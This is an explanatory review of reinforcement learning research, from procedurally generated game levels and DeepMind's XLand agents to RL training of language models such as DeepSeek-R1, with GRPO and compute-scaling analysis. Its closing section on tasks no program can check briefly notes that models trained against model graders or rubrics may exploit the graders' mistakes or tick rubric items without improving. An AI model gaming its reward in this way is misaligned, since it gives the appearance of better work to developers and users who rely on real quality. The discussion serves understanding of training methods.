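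The experiments also pointed to two remedies, a greater variety of training levels and a larger network. Beyond a certain number of levels, adding more raised scores on the training levels as well as on new ones, probably because easy levels taught skills that the hard ones needed. Making the network four times as wide, with about 16 times as many parameters, helped agents learn faster and do better on new levels. The small network that researchers often used for Atari barely learned.

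Neither remedy removed the problem. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant gaps between training and test scores in all 16 ProcGen games for algorithms such as PPO. ProcGen is also an easy test of generality, since a new level has the same rules and goal as the old ones.

### XLand: new games in new worlds

DeepMind varied the goal as well. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D environment with up to three players. A program generates the terrain and places cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in it. Each player can carry objects and has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or briefly removes an object or another player.

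A goal in XLand is a logical formula made up of simple conditions, such as holding an object, being near it or seeing it. For example, a player's goal might be

(hold a purple sphere AND be near a yellow cube) OR (see the opponent)

The player earns one point for every time step on which the formula is true, and a game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Hide and seek needs only one condition per player, since the seeker has to see the hider and the hider has to avoid being seen. With about 200 basic conditions and up to three options of three conditions each, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals. The agent receives its own goal and a camera image, but not its score, so it has to recognise when it has succeeded.

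Most randomly chosen tasks teach an agent nothing, because it either never scores or already does well. Before using a task, the program therefore ran both the agent and a policy of random actions on it ten times. It accepted the task only if all of these conditions held:

- The agent rarely got a high score.
- The agent usually did better than random actions.
- Random actions did badly.

The training tasks therefore changed as the agent improved. DeepMind trained five generations of agents, and each later generation began by learning to copy the best agent of the previous one. To encourage exploration, the first two generations earned rewards for achieving a goal, then for undoing what they had done, then for achieving the goal again.

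Stooke and colleagues tested the agents on held-out games, in 1,678 combinations of game and world with seven sets of other players. They expressed each score as a percentage of what the best mixture of their reference agents achieved.

| Result on held-out games | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the agent scored at all | 91% | 95% |
| Score that it reached in 90% of games | 23% | 82% |
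| Median score | 79% | 112% |

A median of 112% means the agent beat the reference agents, not that it played perfectly. The remaining 5% of games were impossible even for people. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

This is much stronger evidence of generality than ProcGen provides, because the agent had never trained on these games. The agent learned through RL, without human demonstrations. But reward and a varied environment were not enough. Without task selection, the score that agents reached in 90% of games fell by about 65%. Agents that started from scratch with neither task selection nor the exploration reward failed to learn any meaningful policy. This suggests, for the conjecture in *Reward is enough*, that the order of an agent's tasks matters as well as the richness of its environment.

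### Where the XLand agents failed

DeepMind also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the program would generate. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor, and there was no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have been throwing objects around out of a general habit when nothing else worked, rather than searching for a ramp.

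In other tasks the agent never scored. It fell into a chasm it could not escape, a hazard that its training worlds never contained. It could not build several ramps in a row. When another player was programmed to follow it, the agent did not work out that it could lead that player to the required floor.

Further training fixed some of these failures quickly. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the agent initially averaged 39% of the maximum conceivable reward. After 100 million more steps on a task, about 30 minutes of computing, the average rose to 77%, and the agent learned to lead its follower to the right floor. A new agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps averaged 9% and usually earned nothing. Experience of many tasks thus greatly reduced the training needed for the next one, as the argument for general intelligence requires.

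XLand attracted attention from people who forecast AI progress. Its tasks are alike in important ways, though, so an agent that handles all of them has generalised widely but only within one small world. Objects always obey the same physics, and players always have the same controls and gadgets. The goal language describes only how things are arranged at the current moment, so it cannot express "visit the cube and then the sphere" or "build something that will still be standing tomorrow".

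### AdA: learning during the test

The XLand agents had to succeed at a new task using what they already knew. DeepMind then trained the Adaptive Agent (AdA), introduced in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), to learn a new task while attempting it.

AdA's version of XLand includes hidden rules about what happens when objects meet. In one test task, the agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. Bringing one pair of objects together produces a black cube, while another combination destroys the objects the agent needs. The agent can't know in advance which pair is right, so it has to experiment.

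The agent gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory. This memory is a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, and it can draw on observations, actions and rewards from earlier trials. If the agent destroyed the objects in its first trial, it can try a different pair in the second.

The network's weights change only during training, not during these trials. Training used ordinary RL across a pool of 25 billion tasks, with one to six trials at each. Policies that used their memory well received more reward, so training produced a policy that learns from its own experience. Researchers call this approach meta-reinforcement learning.

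More trials raised AdA's score on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. A score of 1 means that AdA did as well as a copy of itself given extra training on the test tasks. According to *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks with one trial and on 72% with 13 trials. It never had more than six trials in training.

DeepMind also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks, and AdA improved from trial to trial about as quickly as they did. The people had practised on 23 tasks beforehand, and some complained that the game lagged. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play. The comparison therefore supports the claim that AdA adapts as fast as people within its world, but it doesn't show that AdA needs as little experience overall.

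AdA failed at a task that people could solve, which required pushing two objects together with a third because touching them would destroy them. Such situations were extremely rare in its training. AdA also scored the same in its first trial whether it had one trial or eight, so it apparently did not explore more when it had later trials in which to benefit. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* notes that this could be the best strategy for these tasks or a flaw in the training.

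### What AdA needed in order to grow

AdA provided some of the best evidence at the time that larger networks could help RL. DeepMind trained versions whose transformers had between 6 million and 265 million parameters. *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* read these median scores off the charts:

| Parameters in the transformer | After 1 trial | After 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 0.49 | 0.77 |
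| 265 million | about 0.65 | 0.95 |

These versions all trained for the same number of steps, which favours the large networks because each of their steps takes more computation. With the same total computation, the 6-million-parameter version could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion, and a mid-sized network with 57 million parameters did best. However, part of the program ran inefficiently with large networks. When DeepMind counted only the computation used to update the weights, larger networks still did better.

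Making the transformer larger did not always help. When the agents trained in a single empty room, performance began to fall once the transformer exceeded 42 million parameters. When they trained on varied terrain, performance kept rising up to 75 million parameters, the largest size in that comparison. The two groups had learned from different teachers, so the terrain may not explain the whole difference.

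The largest network also needed help to start learning. Trained from scratch, the 265-million-parameter version did much worse than one with 23 million, and *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* says it learned "essentially nothing". DeepMind solved this with distillation, in which the large network chose its own actions but also learned to match the action probabilities of a small, already trained agent. After 4 billion steps, it trained on reward alone and overtook the small version.

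A student the same size as its teacher also benefited, even when DeepMind added the teacher's experience to the student's total. The team suspected that a network learns poor internal representations early in training and then has trouble replacing them. If so, the training process caused the failure, not a lack of capacity. AdA did not depend on human examples, since the small teacher had itself learned from reward, but reward alone could not train the large network well.

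### DreamerV3: practising in imagination

AdA's breadth depended on an enormous amount of simulated experience. Methods that learn a world model, which Mania and colleagues had recommended, can learn more from less experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented DreamerV3, one of the most successful of these methods.

Like DDPG, DreamerV3 has an actor and a critic, but they learn from imagined experience. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) and *MuDreamer* (2024) describe the process as follows:

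1. An encoder turns the current observation, such as a camera image, into a compact code, zₜ.
2. A network with a memory state, hₜ, predicts the next code from what has happened so far and the agent's last action.
3. From hₜ and zₜ together, the world model predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue, and it reconstructs the original observation. Its errors on real experience from a replay buffer show how to adjust its weights.
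4. The program picks a state from the buffer and lets the actor choose an action. The world model predicts the resulting state and reward, the actor chooses again, and so on, without any contact with the real environment.
5. The critic learns to estimate the return from each imagined state, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to higher returns.

In this way, a hopper that has fallen a few times could practise recovering from a stumble thousands of times without falling again. But the actor also learns the world model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a certain lean is safe, the actor will practise leaning that way.

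The developers of DreamerV3 wanted one group of settings to work for every task. One obstacle is that rewards differ greatly in size, with a single point in one game and thousands in another. DreamerV3 therefore has its networks predict a compressed version of large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A reward of 1 becomes about 0.7 and a reward of 1,000 becomes about 6.9, so a learning rate that suits one game is much more likely to suit the other. Negative rewards shrink in the same way.

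The developers tuned DreamerV3's settings on two benchmarks and then kept them fixed. With these settings it learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and the continuous control problems of the DeepMind Control Suite, and it set records on three of the benchmarks it had not been tuned on. It was also the first algorithm to collect a diamond in Minecraft from scratch, a task that requires many steps, such as making tools and digging, though the developers had made blocks break faster than in the normal game. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that DreamerV3 finds a diamond only occasionally, and suggests that its memory may be too short for long tasks like this.

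*Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* reports that DreamerV3, too, learned faster and reached higher scores as its size increased from 8 million to 200 million parameters, though the evidence came from a single chart. About 90% of the parameters were in the world model. That may be why DreamerV3 could use a large network in fairly simple games, since a world model learns from every detail it observes and not only from reward.

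However, DreamerV3 is a general training method that produces a separate agent for each task. Each agent starts with a new network, so what one learns in Minecraft does not help another walk. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* leaves training a single world model across many domains to future research.

### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

DeepMind had already trained a single network on a much wider mixture of tasks, but without using reward. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, which covered 604 tasks with one set of weights. It could play Atari games, describe images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm.

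Gato works like a language model. Its developers turned text, images, joint readings and actions into tokens and joined them into long sequences. They assigned each continuous value, such as a torque, to one of 1,024 numbered bins. A transformer with 1.2 billion parameters learned to predict the text and actions in these sequences. To control a robot, Gato receives the latest observation and predicts the tokens of the next action, which the robot carries out. A recorded demonstration at the start of the sequence indicates which task to do.

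Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. This shows that one network of moderate size can store policies for hundreds of very different tasks, which supports the premise that a network can represent what a general agent would need. The result provides much less evidence about learning from reward, because Gato learned by imitation.

RL still contributed indirectly. Many of the recordings came from RL agents that had each trained on a single task, so Gato in effect merged a collection of specialists into one network. This approach still requires training each specialist, and it does not supply one for an unforeseen task.

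Knowledge did not transfer very well between tasks, even when one network learned hundreds of them. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato "does not fully benefit" from its shared network, though Gato's developers expected larger versions to generalise better.

### Why Gato wrote poorly

Gato's replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong. There are more ordinary explanations for this than the idea that an agent trained for control cannot learn language well.

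Gato was small for a language model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, almost 150 times as many. Gato's developers kept it small partly so that it could respond fast enough to control a real robot, whereas a chatbot can take a second or two to answer. Gato could also take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, half as many as GPT-3, so it lost track of a conversation sooner. About 85% of its training samples came from control tasks, and only about 7% were plain text.

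No experiment separated these causes. GPT-2 is a rough comparison. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and the same limit of 1,024 tokens, but it trained entirely on text and could write fairly coherent paragraphs. The small share of text in Gato's training therefore probably mattered a great deal. Gato learned language by predicting text, so its weakness there doesn't show whether reward can teach language.

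### Larger networks for continuous control

RL agents had long been small. AlphaStar had 139 million parameters and OpenAI Five had 158 million, according to *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, and most others had fewer than 50 million. AdA had 533 million in total, including the parts outside its transformer, which apparently made it the largest network anyone had trained from scratch with RL. These three systems played games, however, and agents that controlled simulated bodies often performed worse with larger networks.

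Later work found ways to make larger networks useful for continuous control. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) combined a larger critic with strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its data too closely. Their agent, BRO, also explored optimistically, favouring actions that might turn out better than expected. BRO outperformed the leading algorithms across 40 difficult tasks. It was the first agent without a world model to find near-optimal policies for the DeepMind Control Suite's dog and humanoid, two of the suite's hardest bodies to control.

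BRO learned each task separately. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, went further towards a single agent. Their algorithm, TD-MPC2, learns a world model but does not reconstruct images, as DreamerV3 does. It compresses each observation into a code z and reduces three kinds of error, which in simplified form are

(r̂ − r)² + (Q̂ − y)² + ‖ẑ′ − z′‖²

The terms measure the model's errors in predicting the reward, the value of an action and the next code. A hat marks a prediction, and y is a value target like the one in DDPG. The model can ignore details that do not affect these predictions, such as the pattern on the floor. To act, the agent uses the model to search for a good short sequence of actions, takes the first action and searches again.

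TD-MPC2 learned 104 continuous control tasks one at a time, using the same settings for each. Hansen and colleagues then trained one agent with 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks with different bodies and different kinds of action. Performance rose with the size of the network and the amount of data. This work is closer to the continuous-control argument than XLand or AdA, whose agents chose from lists of movements instead of setting torques. But the 80-task agent learned from recordings of single-task agents, much as Gato did.

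Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, made networks deeper instead of wider, using up to 1,024 layers when most RL networks had two to five. Their agents received no demonstrations and no reward from a designer, only a goal state to reach, such as a position in a maze. The network learned from the agent's own experience which states tend to follow from which actions, and the agent chose actions that made reaching the goal more likely. In simulated movement and object-handling tasks, the greater depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, and agents developed new kinds of behaviour as the network grew.

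Every attempt ends in some state, so even a failed attempt shows the agent how to reach that state. The method suits goals that can be described as a state of the world, but it would be hard to specify a good lesson or a fair decision that way.

### Transfer to unseen tasks in 2026

Larger networks have made it easier to learn many tasks, but transfer to new ones has improved less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning: From First Principles to Reasoning Models* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its kind for continuous control, but lists transfer between tasks, robustness and reliable use outside the laboratory as open problems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still describes working across diverse environments and tasks as a central challenge. It proposes that an agent learn reusable knowledge about objects, physics and the results of actions, and adapt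 it to each task instead of learning a new model every time.

Reward-trained agents have so far transferred best to new tasks that designers could generate from the same components as the training tasks. XLand's designers could produce billions of games because a short formula defines each goal and a program can check it. Nobody has such a generator for the tasks people do at work or at home, and even with one, learning everything from scratch takes a lot of training.

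*Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) gives that expense as one reason researchers have begun to build agents on networks pretrained on text and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such agent, GEA, which handles objects, navigates, plays video games and operates software. In a simulated task of finding and picking up objects, GEA succeeded 83% of the time in unfamiliar scenes. It outperformed an agent trained with RL alone, even though that agent received the exact state of the simulator and GEA did not.

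## 2022 to 2026: reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

Translation researchers had used RL to improve small pretrained networks, mostly by rewarding output that resembled a reference text. From 2022, AI companies applied RL to much larger language models and used better rewards, which came first from people's preferences and later from programs that check answers.

### Learning from human preferences

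RL from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second network, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, as Ramamurthy and colleagues did with pairs of sentences. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. The usual formula converts the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that a person would choose A about 88% of the time. The language model then trains with RL, usually PPO, to write answers that score highly, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.

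OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train InstructGPT in 2022 and then ChatGPT. It reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Training with reward could thus greatly improve how a model used language, although the model had learned the language itself by predicting text.

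### Rewards that a program can check

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no reward model, because it uses tasks whose answers a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the code on a set of tests. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its working.
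2. The program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the others.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The reward usually ignores the working, so the model can learn any method that leads to correct answers.

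A common algorithm for the comparison is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from 2024. It gives answer i an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Other results give these advantages:

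| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect on the weights. But if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why the starting model matters so much. In the earlier example of a ten-token answer, a pretrained network succeeded once in 165 attempts. About 95% of its groups of eight would contain no correct answer, but the model could learn from the other 5%.

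Questions that are too easy also waste computation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and several universities, reports better final results from leaving out groups with identical rewards, and also from permanently dropping questions that the model already answered correctly at least 90% of the time. DeepMind had filtered the tasks in XLand for much the same reason.

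PPO normally trains a critic to estimate how well an answer is going. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained models with GRPO at the Chinese company DeepSeek, explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that the critic is usually about as large as the language model. Its task is also difficult, because it must predict from unfinished working whether the final answer will be right. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward, which requires no extra training.

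The rest of GRPO resembles PPO. Training maximises the average, over all the answers, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × KL

Here ρ is PPO's ratio of new to old probability, and the clip function limits it to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, and β again sets the strength of the penalty.

GRPO does not identify which part of an answer made it correct. If a successful answer includes a page of pointless working, GRPO makes that page more probable too. Only comparing many answers can show that the page did not help.

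### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers normally train a pretrained model on some worked examples before starting RL, but Guo and colleagues skipped this step because they suspected that copying human reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for separating the working from the final answer. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Since a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, these answers together supplied less than 0.7 megabytes of information about correctness.

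On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both scores were well above the human competitors' average. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of school competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The model's written reasoning also became longer, often running to thousands of tokens. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training but became frequent after step 8,000, often where the model revisited its earlier reasoning. Training did not reward these habits separately. They presumably spread because answers that included them were more often correct. *Reward is enough* made a similar prediction about abilities that help an agent earn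 a simple reward.

The pretraining data may explain part of the result. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this data let the model produce plausible solutions that RL could then select. The pretraining data also ran to July 2024, after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics test problems, but its method could not detect paraphrases. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the base model scored only 15.6% before RL.

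R1-Zero was much less impressive outside the kinds of task it had trained on. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read. DeepSeek then trained a more practical model, R1, in several stages. The first stage was training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and the second was RL on checkable tasks. The third was supervised training on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which were correct solutions that the RL-trained model had written. A second round of RL combined checkable tasks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

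| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics, % | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science, % | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, programming contests, rating | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code in several languages, % | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions about format, % | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests, % of comparisons won | 24.7 | 87.6 |

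R1-Zero, which was trained with RL on problems with checkable answers, matched R1 on mathematics and beat it on science, but it was far worse at following instructions and answering open-ended requests.

DeepSeek put the cost of R1-Zero's RL at $202,000, assuming graphics processors rented for $2 an hour each. According to Khatri and colleagues, this stage used 3.75% as much computation as pretraining. RL was still a small part of training, as in LeCun's cake analogy, but it made a large difference to the resulting model.

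### Does RL add new abilities?

R1-Zero could have learned to reason in new ways, or it could have become better at using methods that the base model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

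pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems on Minerva, a mathematics test, than its RL-trained version. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1%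 to 42.5% during RL, while success with 256 attempts fell.

A base model with hundreds of attempts could be guessing the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with valid working in at least one attempt. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because code rarely passes all its tests by chance.

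In a test on only two problems, they also found that the base model assigned high probability to the solutions its RL-trained version wrote. They concluded that the RL-trained models had learned no fundamentally new ways to reason. By contrast, a small model trained to imitate R1's solutions outperformed its base model however many attempts both were given.

That contrast does not show that RL cannot produce new abilities. The small model had learned from R1, whose reasoning had developed through RL on a much larger base model. The experiments also used models of at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short RL runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result, and suggested better exploration and tasks that involve repeated interaction with an environment.

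*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, tested longer training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on several kinds of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 hours of graphics processor time. To keep training stable, they used occasional resets and a penalty for moving away from a reference model. According to Khatri and colleagues, the trained model found new solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. However, a small model has more left to learn, so a large one may not benefit in the same way.

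### Choosing among strategies

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 1,024 attempts per problem and found evidence for both sides. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. RL most often improved success on a single attempt but reduced success over many attempts, especially in mathematics, as Yue and colleagues had reported.

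The opposite happened on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved. The Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics training data, the effect on a set of contest programming problems reversed. On the 2025 AIME, the number of problems solved over many attempts rose for one model and fell for the other, although both had trained on the same data.

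To find out what had changed, Cheng and colleagues compared the Qwen model's solutions before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 answers to each. A language model grouped the solutions by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly. After RL, 11 answers used binary search, a much faster method.

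Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) that none of 16 answers will use it. The binary search may therefore have been rare before RL rather than absent.

Cheng and colleagues explain the results with a simplified mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose it has three strategies, A, B and C, for some type of problem, and uses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the training problems favour B and C equally, RL suppresses A and keeps the ratio of B to C, so B rises to 75% and C to 25%. A new problem that needs C becomes easier, and one that needs A becomes almost impossible.

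In this mathematical model, success over N attempts depends mainly on problems that the language model solves about once in N attempts. RL can make these problems much easier or too hard to solve in N attempts, so it can raise or lower the number of problems solved. Because the analysis assumes a fixed list of strategies, it shows that RL can broaden success without new strategies but leaves open whether RL ever creates them.

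RL can have large practical effects even when it only makes a model's existing methods more likely. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the model can already do each one but gets it right only 70% of the time. It will complete the task in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 97%, the model will complete the task 54% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics always improved mathematical performance, but its effects on other subjects varied. The Qwen and Gemma models' scores often changed in opposite directions on the same test. Supervised training on worked solutions generally caused more forgetting than RL did, especially in the Gemma model. RL on one kind of task therefore did not reliably produce general ability, which depended heavily on what the base model had learned and on how varied the RL tasks were.

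### What more RL computation buys

A reasoning model's developer can use more computation for RL training, or its user can use more by letting the model write a longer chain of working for each question. In October 2025, Toby Ord, who had estimated how little information each RL attempt provides, compared the two approaches using charts OpenAI had released for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

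OpenAI's charts plotted scores on the AIME against the logarithm of computation. Over the range they covered, the points lay roughly on a straight line:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C)

Using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. Using 100 times as much RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%, or a little over 16 points for each tenfold increase. RL training therefore needed roughly twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. An improvement that takes 100 times as much computation per answer would take about 10,000 times as much RL training.

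A later chart for o3 showed a roughly similar pattern, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL training raising the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord also argued that much of the benefit of RL came from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive.

RL had still been good value because spending on it started so low. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that the leading companies were approaching that point, and that xAI had reached it with Grok 4 in July 2025.

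The 10,000-fold figure is a rough estimate. It comes from one company's charts of performance on one mathematics competition, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axes of the o1 charts. A percentage score is also an imperfect measure of ability, since the last problems on a test may be much harder than the first. Most importantly, the estimate applies to particular training methods, and better methods could improve performance more with the same computation.

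Khatri and colleagues tested many such methods in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They described the success rate R after an amount of RL computation C with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation that produces half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. When B is 2, close to what Khatri and colleagues measured in some experiments, the model has made 10% of the possible gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid, so a ninefold increase in computation produces most of the improvement.

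Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its forecast closely matched the results up to 100,000. They also found that training methods had different ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other changes, such as different ways of averaging over answers, mostly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

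A larger base model had a much higher performance limit and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computation. Allowing longer answers during training slowed early progress but eventually gave better results.

These findings are compatible with Ord's. The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when the computation axis is logarithmic, and Ord assumed that OpenAI's points came from that section. The ceiling limits what developers can gain by running the same training for longer, but improving the method or the base model can raise it. However, Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on unseen problems from the same collection they trained on, so the curves are weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task.

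In 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested predictions on other kinds of task. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming began to level off, as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and less so for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's April 2026 announcement of its Muse Spark model, which reported gains in training scores that followed a straight line.

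Neither curve is a general law. The effect of doubling the amount of RL is predictable in mathematics, but nobody has published evidence that the same curves hold over the enormous increases that Ord discussed.

### Tasks that no program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works best when answers can be checked against a known solution, which isn't possible for tasks like writing a letter of condolence or a business plan. Developers can use another model to grade these tasks, but RL may then teach the model being trained to exploit the grader's mistakes.

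DeepSeek used model graders to make R1 more helpful. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of answers four times, and DeepSeek randomised their order to reduce the effect of position. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and balanced their lengths so that longer answers would not have an advantage. It then trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs. The final stage of R1's training, which included this reward, raised its scores on two tests of open-ended requests, from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on ArenaHard.

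These are large gains, but GPT-4 Turbo, another language model, graded the answers on both tests, so some of the improvement could reflect preferences that language models share. Human votes are a more independent check. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, R1 tied for first place in January 2025 after an adjustment for length and formatting. This shows that a model trained partly with model graders could please human readers, but not how much the final stage contributed to the result.

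Longer training with preference rewards caused problems. In one DeepSeek experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says this stage was feasible only because earlier training had made the model's reasoning solid. Guo and colleagues concluded that scaling up RL was still an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build.

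A rubric can make grading easier by dividing a vague judgement into specific questions, which a grader can answer more consistently. For medical advice, the questions might include whether the answer mentions a drug's side effects and whether it tells the patient when to see a doctor. But the model can then learn to mention every item without giving better advice, and the rubric may omit something important. A grader is more reliable when it has a reference answer. DeepSeek used such a grader to decide whether solutions were correct when simple rules could not, but it used the results to choose examples for supervised training, which gives the model less opportunity to exploit the grader's mistakes than RL does.

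Long tasks raise a related problem, even when success is easy to recognise. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language models, noted that models were producing 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer during RL on mathematics and code. More ambitious tasks might need 1 million to 100 million, and feedback could take hours or days to arrive. A single reward at the end would have to guide a huge number of choices. Lambert was slightly pessimistic about this approach, partly because such tasks resembled complex robotics, where learning everything from the final reward was not the leading method.

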